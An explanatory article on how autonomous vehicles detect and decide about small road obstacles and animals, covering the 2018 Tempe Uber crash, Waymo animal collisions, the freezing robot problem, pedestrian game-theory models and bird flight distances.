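**Anomaly detection** looks for things unlike the training data. One version uses the raw scores before the software converts them to percentages. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0.5 give the same percentages as 12, 11 and 10.5, so the percentages don't show that the heron scored low for everything. If familiar objects usually get a top score of about 10, the software can flag any object whose best score is below 5. Other versions learn what a normal road surface looks like and flag the patches that differ.

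False alarms are the usual problem, because the car checks so many pictures. At ten pictures a second, a detector that wrongly flags one picture in 10,000 raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes. Requiring several alarms in a row is of limited help, since an odd shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another a tenth of a second later. In the first snowfall of the year, the whole street looks unusual, so the detector may flag nearly everything. The detector also misses unfamiliar animals that resemble a familiar object and get a high score under the wrong name.

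**Vision-language models** learn from huge numbers of pictures paired with text, so they can often name an animal that nobody has labelled in driving data. Another part of the system usually marks the region containing the obstacle first. The model then either describes that region or compares it with a list of phrases, such as "a duck on a road", "a lump of snow" and "a paper bag", and picks the closest. The planner can use the answer to predict whether the obstacle will move.

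These models can describe things that are not there, and they may give a fluent answer about a duck only 6 pixels tall. A model given a list of phrases picks the best match even if none is right. Large models are also slow. If an answer takes one second, the car covers 14 metres at 50 km/h and 1.4 metres at 5 km/h. It therefore makes sense to let clustering or an occupancy grid trigger the braking, and to use the slower model to identify the object once the car has nearly stopped.

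### What a size threshold throws away

All these methods also report harmless objects, and the obvious remedy is to ignore anything small. Suppose a fleet meets the objects below over one winter and stops for everything it does not ignore. The sizes and counts are invented, but the heights are realistic.

| Object | Height | Times met | Ignore below 15 cm | Ignore below 30 cm | Ignore below 45 cm |
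|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat litter | 10 cm | 50 | Ignores | Ignores | Ignores |
| Sitting duck | 20 cm | 2 | Stops | Ignores | Ignores |
| Snow clump | 25 cm | 30 | Stops | Ignores | Ignores |
| Cat | 25 cm | 3 | Stops | Ignores | Ignores |
| Paper bag | 35 cm | 15 | Stops | Stops | Ignores |
| Small dog | 40 cm | 2 | Stops | Stops | Ignores |
| **False stops** | | | **45** | **15** | **0** |
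| **Animals ignored** | | | **0** | **5** | **7** |

With no threshold, the fleet would make 95 false stops. A threshold of 15 centimetres removes 50 of them, and the cars still stop for every animal. Raising it to 30 centimetres also removes the 30 stops for snow clumps, but the cars then ignore both ducks and all three cats. No height threshold can separate a cat from a snow clump of the same size, so the car needs other evidence, such as movement or a reliable label.

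Real height thresholds are less precise than the table suggests, because the car has to measure the height first. With beams 68 centimetres apart at 30 metres, a cat may return no points or only a single row, which gives a measured height of zero. A rule meant to ignore litter would also ignore the cat until the car was much closer. The same rule is dangerous for people, since an adult lying in the road may be no more than 25 centimetres high.

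### The Tempe crash

The best-documented failure of this kind happened on the evening of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90 with a safety driver, was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h) when its radar first detected her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the software's actions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

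| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
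| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to assign her a direction, it used the direction in which a vehicle or bicycle would normally travel in that lane. A walking person covers about 4 metres in 3 seconds, so a list of her positions would have shown that she was crossing. Uber also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

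Detection came early enough for the car to stop. At 5.6 seconds, the car was more than 100 metres away and could have stopped in about 28 metres by braking at 7 metres per second squared, the most the system allowed.

The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before the crash. By 1.2 seconds before, this was no longer possible and the system recognised an emergency. It then did nothing for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". Uber had added the delay because the system sometimes detected hazards that did not exist and might have braked violently for them. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the safety driver was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the driver. After that, the software calculated that its permitted braking could not prevent the crash. Its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to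 reduce the impact, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h).

Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. A rough calculation from the investigators' published speeds and times suggests that immediate braking within that limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. With the limit of 20 that Uber adopted afterwards, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. The car could have slowed much more if the software had kept track of her movement and started braking seconds earlier.

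The NTSB found that the probable cwas the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

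After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake at once even if braking could only soften the impact. The company reported no rise in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and stopped the car in time.

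The crash is poor evidence of how today's robotaxis behave, because the software was a development version from early 2018 and its maker had corrected the specific faults by the end of that year. But it shows that a car can detect an obstacle for more than five seconds without responding, and that a measure meant to prevent needless braking can delay necessary braking. Anyone judging a current system could test for the same fault by showing it an object whose label keeps changing, such as a flock that breaks up or a dog half hidden by falling snow, and checking whether the system keeps its estimate of the object's speed after each change.

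### The record of animal collisions

Waymo's cars had at least 14 collisions with animals between mid-2021 and early December 2025, five of them fatal to the animal, according to a San Francisco Chronicle analysis of federal data cited in Newswav's *Waymo hits dog in San Francisco*. One of these collisions killed a small dog in San Francisco in May 2023. *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’* (Guzman, 2023) reported that Waymo sent condolences to the dog's owner.

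The total has risen since then. Companies must send an account of each reportable crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA's file for May 2026 includes a crash in Los Angeles in which a domestic animal ran into the road and made contact with the front right side of a Waymo that was slowing for it. According to another account filed with NHTSA, a dog came out from between two parked cars in San Francisco in June 2026, and the self-driving car slowed and steered left but still hit it.

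Many of the animals gave the cars little time:

- In August 2024, a small dog ran out from between parked cars in San Francisco. The car braked heavily and its front tyre touched the dog just as it came to a stop, in the account that Waymo gave NHTSA.
- In January 2025, an animal came through a gap in a queue of traffic in Tempe and died under a car doing 21 miles per hour, as NHTSA's file records.
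- In September 2025, what appeared to be a cat came from behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street in Austin, Texas, according to NHTSA.

Better recognition would probably not have prevented all of these. A dog that runs at 5 metres per second from 2 metres beyond the car's path reaches it in 0.4 seconds. A car at 20 miles per hour (32 km/h) covers 3.6 metres in that time. It needs about 9.5 metres to stop on a dry road, including a half-second delay, and about 25 metres on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, so only a lower speed past the parked cars would help.

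An October 2024 collision is harder to excuse in this way. According to an account in NHTSA's files, a Waymo going 31 miles per hour in San Francisco ran into a small dog that was already lying in the road, apparently because another vehicle had hit it. A detector or a size threshold is likely to miss a low, motionless animal in an unusual posture. But it is unclear from the account whether the software detected the dog, or whether the vehicle ahead had hidden it until the last moment. Waymo wrote these accounts itself, and they describe what the car did far more fully than what its software recognised.

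### The dog in San Francisco and the duck in Austin

On 30 November 2025, a Waymo carrying a family hit an unleashed dog in San Francisco's Western Addition at around 8 p.m. A passenger guessed the dog's weight at 20 to 30 pounds (9 to 14 kilograms). He said the car drove on while his children screamed and he tried to find a way to stop it on the screen, according to KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*. Waymo said its car had "made contact with a small, unleashed dog" and that its cars have an 11 times lower rate of injury-causing crashes than human drivers, but that figure is about injuries to people and has little bearing on dogs. The city's animal control agency had an unconfirmed report that the owners had the dog put down, and The Frisc later reported this as fact.

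The federal file that probably describes this collision lists the car's speed as 20 miles per hour and records that its front right side hit a "domestic animal". NHTSA's published version does not show whether the car braked. The passenger doubted that a human driver would have avoided the dog, but thought one would have reacted to the bump and the screaming.

Residents said a self-driving car killed a duck in 2026 near Mueller Lake Park in Austin, where the company Avride was testing. One resident, Lewis Pierce, said the car ran a stop sign before hitting the duck and did not slow down or stop afterwards. Avride denied that the car ran the stop sign, but confirmed that it was investigating a "wildlife collision" and paused testing on the roads around the lake, according to Axios' *Residents say self-driving car killed duck in Mueller*.

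A safety driver was behind the wheel and also failed to prevent the collision. In its replies, Avride did not explain whether the software missed the duck, detected it but ignored it because it was small, or recognised it too late to stop. Each failure would need a different fix. In both cities, witnesses said the car kept driving after the impact, which suggests that engineers should also check whether their cars can detect a light bump and respond to it.

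### Why the counts are too low and the comparisons weak

Crash reports miss small animals partly because companies can report only the collisions they notice. A pigeon under a wheel may leave no mark and barely register on the car's sensors. Until June 2025, the federal rules covered any physical contact, but NHTSA's current rule for minor crashes requires property damage and a further condition, such as an expected cost above $1,000 or the car having struck something itself. A wild duck is nobody's property, so a collision that kills one without damaging the car may not count.

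State records are even less complete. The Frisc found that the Western Addition dog and a cat killed nearby a month earlier were in the federal data but not in California's, although Waymo had told the state about hitting a raccoon and a vacuum cleaner. California's rules at the time required crash reports only from testing, and Waymo does most of its driving there as a commercial service. The state was planning to extend the rules to all operations and to cover "phantom braking", in which a car brakes for an object that doesn't exist. Records of both crashes and phantom braking would be valuable, because a company can reduce either by accepting more of the other.

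*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas, over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. But the study doesn't count crashes with animals separately. It also cites an estimate that more than half of all US crashes in 2019 went unreported, and few people would report hitting a small animal such as a squirrel to the police.

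The available numbers allow only a crude comparison of how often Waymo's cars and human drivers hit animals. Newswav cites an estimate that cars hit 5.4 million cats a year. If that figure is for the United States, where people drive about 3.2 trillion miles annually, it comes to one cat every 600,000 miles. Dividing the 127 million driverless miles Waymo had reported by then by its 14 known animal collisions gives one every 9 million miles. Waymo's rate would then be about 15 times lower, even though the human figure counts only cats. However, the cat figure is a rough estimate that includes unreported collisions and covers country roads as well as cities, while Waymo's count includes only collisions that someone noticed and that the rules required it to report.

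## Deciding whether to stop, and how a stop becomes a standoff

Once the software has detected something in the road, even if it can't identify it, the planner has to decide whether to stop. It weighs the chance of doing harm by continuing against the drawbacks of stopping, which are small for one car on a dry, empty street but can be serious on snow with a driver close behind.

### The stop rule as a sum

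Let p be the chance that driving on would hit something that matters, H the harm that would result, and C the cost of stopping. The car should stop when

p × H > C

This is the same as stopping when p is greater than C/H, so the worse the possible harm, the smaller the chance needed to justify a stop. C and H have to be in the same unit. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, use seconds, by asking how much time a person would give up to avoid a bad outcome. The harms and chances below are invented. Stopping is as bad as losing 30 seconds, with 20 for the delay and 10 for a 1 in 100,000 chance of a rear-end crash as bad as losing a million seconds.

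| Object | Chance of harm | Harm | Expected cost of driving on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified gull, likely to fly | 10% | 200 s | 20 s | Drive on |
| Unidentified object | 0.1% | 1,000,000 s | 1,000 s | Stop |
| Possible child | 1% | 100,000,000 s | 1,000,000 s | Stop |

Whether the car stops for the gull depends on the value engineers give a gull's life. If they doubled that value, the car would stop. It would also stop for a dozen gulls at the original value, because the expected loss would be 240 seconds.

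The car should stop for the possible child under any plausible figures. With the figures used here, it should stop for the unidentified object if there is more than a 1 in 33,000 chance that the object is a person or something else that would make a collision serious. Even if a detector is 99.9% sure the object is a paper bag, the car should stop if the other 0.1% could be a person. Engineers can't measure a detector's reliability that finely for objects it has rarely met, so in practice a cautious car stops for almost anything it can't identify. nuTonomy's ranked rules go further. Putting "hit nothing" at the top has the same effect as making H infinite, so any chance above zero is enough to make the car stop.

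### Stopping, slowing or steering round

A hard stop can hurt the people inside the car, as well as risking a rear-end crash on snow. Richman (2026) reports in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* that sudden braking and unpredictable manoeuvres in Waymo and Zoox cars injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work.

Suppose the car meets the same unidentified object on snow, with another driver following closely, and a hard stop now has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a rear-end crash. The planner might compare four options, again with invented figures, in seconds:

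| Option | Delay | Risk from traffic or skidding | Risk of hitting the object | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Brake hard to a stop | 20 | 500 | 0 | 520 |
| Steer round | 3 | 200 | 20 | 223 |
| Slow gently to 15 km/h and look again | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |

Slowing is the best option because it gives the sensors a closer view, reduces the harm if the car hits the object, and still leaves time to stop. However, ignoring any reaction delay, slowing from 36 to 15 km/h at 1 metre per second squared takes 41 metres, and stopping from there takes about 4 more on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2. A car that first detects the object at 30 metres has to brake hard unless it was already travelling at about 30 km/h or less.

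Steering round an obstacle also needs room. It may be the best choice on a dry street with an empty lane alongside, but snowbanks often take up the space the car would use.

### Why the same sum keeps the car where it is

Once the car has stopped, it has already incurred the penalty for hard braking, and waiting adds only a penalty for lost time. If the planner repeats the calculation every second, the penalty for waiting one more second is 1, while the expected penalty for driving into the object is still 1,000. The car waits, and because the figures are the same a second later, it waits again. It may already have lost ten minutes, but that doesn't affect the decision because moving off would not recover them.

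Counting other people's time helps less than one might expect. With ten drivers queuing behind, each further second of waiting counts as 11 seconds of people's time instead of 1. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who spent 50 minutes behind two stationary Waymos at an intersection before she called the police. The harm is far greater when a stopped car blocks an ambulance, as one did in Austin according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), or stands in an intersection during a power cut, as Fortune (2025) reported from San Francisco. A planner can account for these delays and harms only if the car recognises the situation.

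An engineer might instead let the delay add up until it outweighs the risk. With these figures, the car would drive into the object after 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, without any new information about it.

Waiting does provide a little information. Suppose the object is equally likely to be a gull or a lump of snow, and one gull in five stays put for a whole minute. If nothing has moved after a minute, the chance that it is a gull falls from 50% to 17%:

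(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.17

A person who has collapsed also stays still. If an object hasn't moved for a minute, it is less likely to be a gull and more likely, relative to a gull, to be an injured person, so a planner can't treat stillness as a sign that it is safe to go.

The car waits as long as the bird is there, and the bird has no reason to leave because a quiet car stopped several metres away does it no harm. This standoff can last until the bird gets bored or hungry, something frightens it, or someone moves the car. A snowbank produces the same result, since it stays until it melts or someone digs it out.

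### The freezing robot problem

Robotics researchers had studied a similar failure in robots moving through crowds before robotaxis carried passengers. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named it the freezing robot problem in 2010. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) explains that in a sufficiently complex setting, the planner judges every forward path unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres.

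A self-driving car may stop because its predictions become less certain the further ahead they are. Suppose a street is 7 metres wide, with one person at each kerb, and the software can estimate each person's speed across the street only to within 1 metre per second. In 2 seconds, each person could be 2 metres into the road, leaving a gap of 3 metres for a car 1.8 metres wide. In 3 seconds, the gap could be down to 1 metre. A planner that requires a path clear of every position the two might reach will find none, even if both people are standing and talking. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this growth in uncertainty an "uncertainty explosion".

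Trautman argues that uncertainty isn't the main cause. His planner gives each possible robot path an expected cost, which is

J(robot's path) = ∫ c(robot's path, other people's paths) × p(other people's paths) d(other people's paths)

Here c combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions, and p is the probability of each set of movements by the other people, given what the robot has observed. The integral adds up c over all those sets, weighted by p. If the robot could predict everyone perfectly, only one set would remain, and J would just be the value of c for a route between known paths. But each extra person takes up more of the same floor, so with enough people J is very high even for the best path. Better prediction therefore lets a robot cope with a somewhat denser crowd before it freezes, but doesn't stop it from freezing in a crowd that is denser still.

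People get through such crowds because they make room for one another. Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. The method starts with separate predictions for each person and for the robot, then reduces the probability of any combination in which two of them come too close. For a pair at distance d, it multiplies the probability by

1 − α × exp(−d² / 2h²)

where h sets the safety distance and α the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two would be in the same place, 0.40 at distance h and 0.99 at three times h. The likeliest combinations that remain are those in which both step slightly aside.

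Trautman tested this in a busy dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, in 488 runs, some of which used other methods. At nearly one person per square metre, the most complete version of the method did about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

The remedy depends on others giving way. Trautman's robot at first predicts that people will cooperate, but if someone keeps coming, the new observations outweigh that prediction and the robot goes round. A car facing a gull that stays put would likewise stop predicting that the bird will move, and if it has no room to go round, it is stuck again. Perfect prediction would not solve this, because the software may already be right that the bird will stay, and one bird is enough to block the only lane.

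*Frozone* (2020) predicts which pedestrians are likely to block a robot, works out the area where the robot could freeze, and steers it away from that area early. Because this approach doesn't assume cooperation, it suits animals better in principle than methods that do, but a car between two snowbanks has fewer directions to choose from than a robot on an open floor.

### Playing chicken with a car that always yields

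In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, applies it to a pedestrian and a car at a crossing. Each would like to go first, and both would much rather wait than collide. The table gives invented payoffs in seconds, with the pedestrian's first and the car's second:

| | Car goes | Car yields |
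|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 | 0, −5 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, 0 | −5, −5 |

A pedestrian does better to wait unless they expect the car to yield. Most people wait for a human driver, who may be drunk or looking at a phone. But if a car always yields, every pedestrian gains 5 seconds by crossing in front of it instead of waiting.

The order of moves matters too. Michieli and Badia's *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) includes a version in which the pedestrian first decides whether to step out, and the car then decides whether to brake. Solving such a game starts with the last move, which is the car's. If someone is already in front of the car, its best choice is to brake, and a pedestrian who knows this can step out.

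The table also shows how small a threat would change the pedestrian's mind. If the car failed to yield once in 200,000 encounters, the expected loss from stepping out would be 5 seconds, the same as from waiting. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) reaches a similar result with a more detailed model, Sequential Chicken. The pedestrian and the car approach a crossing point over a row of squares. On each turn, both choose simultaneously whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast). The model works backwards from the possible endings, in which one passes first or they collide, to find the best choice at every earlier position. When the two are equally far away, each should yield with a probability that rises towards one half as they get closer. Once only one of them has slowed down, the other goes first. There is always some chance that neither yields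 in time, and the model depends on it, because without it one side could always push ahead.

A company can't put this into practice as it stands. In a city with a million such encounters a day, cars that refused to yield once in 200,000 encounters would refuse five times a day, and some of those pedestrians would already be in the road. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, call deliberate collisions unethical and note that the law might treat a death as premeditated. They suggest replacing rare collisions with frequent, milder penalties, such as sounding the horn, squirting water, or coming close enough to make a person uncomfortable. The legal status of even these is unclear.

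Coming close is also less safe on snow. Camara and Fox calculate the distances at which a pedestrian can no longer get clear but the car can still stop, so the pedestrian has to trust the car. They take a car 1.8 metres wide, travelling at 18 km/h with a half-second delay, and a pedestrian who reacts in one second and walks at 1.4 metres per second. On a dry road, this zone runs from about 11 metres away down to 4. On snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, it ends at 9 metres. At 36 km/h on the same snow, the zone disappears, because the car needs about 30 metres to stop and the pedestrian can still get clear from as close as 23. A car that drove at someone as a bluff could therefore be unable to stop in time.

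### What happened when people played

Camara and Fox describe several tests of Sequential Chicken. People first played it as a board game. Pairs then walked towards each other while a lidar tracked them, and only 11% of their actions departed from the best play under the fitted model. But in the best fit, they treated a collision as no worse than losing about 3 seconds, presumably because bumping into someone in a laboratory is harmless. In virtual reality, with a simulated car approaching, people cared far more about avoiding a crash than about saving time.

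Soni and Fox ran the first test with a real self-driving vehicle, a small one-passenger model. For safety it moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the 27 participants had to take short steps, one per floor tile, to match its speed. A passenger held a handle that cut the power when released. Each participant crossed 20 times. About a tenth of the 5,773 recorded moments involved a real conflict over who would go first, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of those.

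As the distance fell from 4 metres to 1 metre, people became more likely to yield, much as the model predicts. The fitted penalty for a collision was again about 3 seconds, whereas Soni and Fox would expect millions of seconds in real traffic. The slow speed and the passenger's handle probably explain much of the difference. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the curve more than any specific value for use in a car.

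The passenger also had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three stops are very little evidence, but they are a direct example of people pushing harder because they knew the vehicle would stop.

Millard-Ball's prediction also requires pedestrians to know which cars are self-driving. The Drive notes that while self-driving cars share the road with others, pedestrians may wait because they can't tell which kind is coming. This gives today's robotaxis little protection, because their roof sensors make them easy to recognise.

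### Why a gull is a poor opponent

In *How humans and animals might ruin the autonomous vehicle utopia* (Billington, 2019), the researchers Jason Thompson and Gemma Read suggest that any "mildly intelligent animal" might learn that self-driving cars are no threat. This is a reasonable guess, since city birds get used to many harmless things, but Thompson and Read offer no data on animals.

The game of chicken is a poor model of a car's encounter with an animal. A pedestrian wants to cross and loses time by waiting, but a gull eating a chip in the road is already where it wants to be. A pedestrian can also hear from others that the car sometimes fails to yield, and act on that. A gull can respond only to what it sees, hears or has experienced, so a threat that the car carries out once in 200,000 encounters would have no effect on it. Some animals also react to danger by standing still, so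 a threat can keep them in the road.

Sequential Chicken has another limit, which applies to people too. To ensure that every game ends, Fox and his colleagues left out the option of stopping completely. Both players always move forward, so every game ends with either one player passing first or a collision. The model can explain how a car comes to yield, but it can't represent a standoff in which the gull and the car both stand still.

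### Three Waymos and two men

In December 2025 a video of three driverless Waymos blocking a San Francisco street got more than 4.4 million views. Waymo told the Epoch Times that two of the cars, both empty, had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street (Zhou, 2025, *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*). The third then stopped behind them. Jalopnik's *Waymo Three Way Is Not As Thrilling At It Sounds* says the blockage ended only after a Waymo employee arrived. Waymo's roadside team manually drove the two cars that had made contact back to the depot.

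Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, told Zhou that human drivers settle such moments with eye contact and body language, while each self-driving car follows its own rules for staying safe. That may explain the behavior of the third car, which had an obstacle ahead and a rule against hitting it. It is less clear that it explains the other two, because the video shows only the aftermath, and a car may have good reason to stay put after even a slight collision until someone has checked it. The case shows that one company's cars can block each other even though they could, in principle, exchange messages and agree on which should reverse.

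Zhou also describes two earlier blockages. In April 2024, six Waymos stopped at the entrance to a San Francisco freeway, and drivers got out to move traffic cones so that they could pass. That November, two Waymos were stuck behind an Amazon van, and a third, coming the other way, had stopped beside the van with a fourth behind it. Human drivers would probably have resolved this by having one side back up.

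Some people block a car on purpose. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men in San Francisco who stood in front of a Waymo and asked the passenger for her phone number. She filmed them and shouted at them to move, but the car could not go forward.

At an ordinary crossing, a pedestrian in a hurry gets out of the way after a few seconds, but these men wanted to hold the car, so the delay benefited them and hurt the passenger. A human driver can't lawfully run anyone over either, but can reverse, argue or look ready to move, and the men could not have been sure what a driver would do. Programming the car to threaten people would be a poor solution, because it can't reliably distinguish harassment from confusion, drunkenness or a request for help.

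### The dispute over assertive driving

By 2025 Waymo had decided that its cars were too passive. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, said the cars had to be "confidently assertive" for Waymo to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. His example was a delivery truck stopped in the lane. The law forbids crossing a double yellow line, but drivers shouldn't obstruct traffic either, so most people go round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do too.

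One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking a Waymo downtown, after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, but no longer worries about it. Waymo also argues that assertive driving makes its cars more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. The argument has some merit, because a driver who waits when everyone expects them to go can confuse people and tempt them into risky overtaking.

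Some pedestrians are less convinced. One man told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front on a crosswalk. Police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Maxwell (2026) reports in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* that a CNN investigation found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Federal regulators opened an investigation into Waymos that allegedly passed stopped school buses, and schools in Austin reported 19 violations, according to MotorBiscuit.

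The most serious consequences came in November 2026. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a Waymo that tried to get round police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, California banned the company's robotaxis from freeways that month, citing a string of incidents, and Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its software over problems with closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections.

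These incidents don't prove that the more assertive software was to blame. A car can pass a school bus because it failed to recognise the bus's stop sign, and an older, less assertive version might have done the same. Waymo's safety record doesn't rule out the software as the cause either. The company reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers over 100 million miles, but that total doesn't separate the miles before the change from those after it.

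A self-driving car should go round a delivery truck that blocks its way, but not a school bus with its lights flashing or a line of police cars. Making the car more assertive is therefore only as safe as its ability to tell these apart. Under the stop rule, engineers may reasonably give more weight to delay once p is reliably low. But Uber's one-second delay before emergency braking in Tempe shows the danger of raising the threshold merely because the car stops too often.

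Millard-Ball questions whether yielding is a fault. He accepts that it puts self-driving cars at a disadvantage in dense city centres, but cities could respond by giving pedestrians more of the street and keeping cars to the edges. The alternative he describes is to fence off pavements, remove crosswalks and punish jaywalkers so that traffic doesn't have to slow down. Whoever loses time by waiting will tend to see the problem differently, and a company that sells rides has an interest in making them shorter.

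The least controversial way for a car to be assertive with gulls is Ludwick's, which is to cross the line and drive around them if the opposite lane is clear. On a street that snowbanks have narrowed to a single lane, the car can't go around, so it can only continue through the spot where the birds are standing.

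## Creeping forward to end a standoff

When a car can't drive round the birds in its lane, it can edge towards them, as nuTonomy's cars did in Boston. Creeping means moving at walking pace or slower, ready to stop at once. It can give the sensors a new view, show other people that the car is about to go, and prompt an animal to leave. It also shrinks the gap that made the stop safe, so engineers need to decide in advance how close the car may get.

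### Creeping to see more

Published planning software makes a car creep forward mainly to get a better view. Apollo, the open-source driving software led by the Chinese company Baidu, has a separate creep stage for junctions. After halting at a stop sign, the car edges forward to check the crossing road before it commits to driving across. Autoware's junction software can do much the same where a wall or parked cars hide the crossing lane.

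Most of the benefit of creeping forward comes at the end of the movement. Suppose the corner of a snowbank is 4 metres ahead of the roof sensor and 3 metres to its left, and the crossing lane is 8 metres ahead. The line of sight past the corner meets that lane 3 × 8/4 = 6 metres to the left, and the bank hides everything beyond. Creeping 1 metre extends the view to 7 metres, creeping 2 extends it to 9, and creeping 3 extends it to 15.

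Moving closer also helps the car identify something in its own lane. With lidar beams 1.3 degrees apart, a gull 40 centimetres tall shows up as one or two rows of points at 10 metres and three or four at 5 metres.

Some planning research treats creeping forward as a way to gain information. It uses models called partially observable Markov decision processes, which include a probability for each thing the car can't observe. In these models, an action's value depends partly on what it will reveal. Suppose the software has ruled out a person, and a white lump in the lane has a 95% chance of being snow and a 5% chance of being a duck. If hitting a duck is as bad as losing 2,000 seconds, driving on has an expected loss of 100 seconds. Calling for help loses 60 seconds, so without a closer look the car should call.

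Suppose that creeping takes 3 seconds and always reveals whether the object is a duck or snow. The car then has to call for help only in the 5% of cases with a duck, and the average penalty falls to 3 + 0.05 × 60 = 6 seconds. If the closer view mistakes one duck in ten for snow, the average penalty is about 16 seconds, which is still lower than for calling straight away. The figures are invented, but they show that creeping can be worthwhile even if it doesn't move the bird.

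The junction software solves an easier problem in one respect. It assumes that the few metres in front of the bumper are free and that the danger lies to the side, whereas in a standoff the gull is standing directly in front of the car.

### Creeping as a signal

When a car creeps forward, people understand that it is about to go. A pedestrian who has been hesitating may wave the car through or hurry across, and a driver blocking a junction may back up. Creeping forward doesn't work on anyone who wants to hold the car in place, such as the two men who trapped a passenger in San Francisco. It can also make things worse between two self-driving cars, since each may creep forward and then stop for the other, leaving both with less room to turn.

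A gull can only react to something large coming closer.

### How close birds let a vehicle come

Biologists measure this response by the flight initiation distance, which is the distance between a threat and an animal when the animal starts to flee. DeVault, Blackwell and colleagues put raccoon carcasses on quiet roads in Ohio and drove a pickup truck at the vultures that came to feed (*Effects of Vehicle Speed on Flight Initiation by Turkey Vultures*, 2014). McLeod, Guay and colleagues approached 39 species of waterbird near Melbourne (*Buses, Cars, Bicycles and Walkers*, 2013). Guenin, Pakula and colleagues released captive-bred mallards one at a time on an unused road in South Carolina and drove a truck towards each one (*Inefficacy of mallard flight responses to approaching vehicles*, 2024).

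| Study | Birds | Vehicle speed | Average distance at which they fled |
|---|---|---|---|
| McLeod and colleagues | Waterbirds | 10 km/h | 60 m |
| DeVault and colleagues | Turkey vultures | 30 km/h | 74 m |
| DeVault and colleagues | Turkey vultures | 60 km/h | 94 m |
| DeVault and colleagues | Turkey vultures | 90 km/h | 137 m |
| Guenin and colleagues | Mallards that fled before the truck braked | 40 km/h | 83 m |
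| Guenin and colleagues | Mallards that fled before the truck braked | 60 km/h | 30 m |

A city gull still 5 metres from the bumper has let the car come much closer than most of these birds would. At the average distances, it would have left long before the car had to stop. McLeod and colleagues worked at a site with restricted access, where birds met few people. They tested no gulls and drove at terns, which belong to the same family, only three times.

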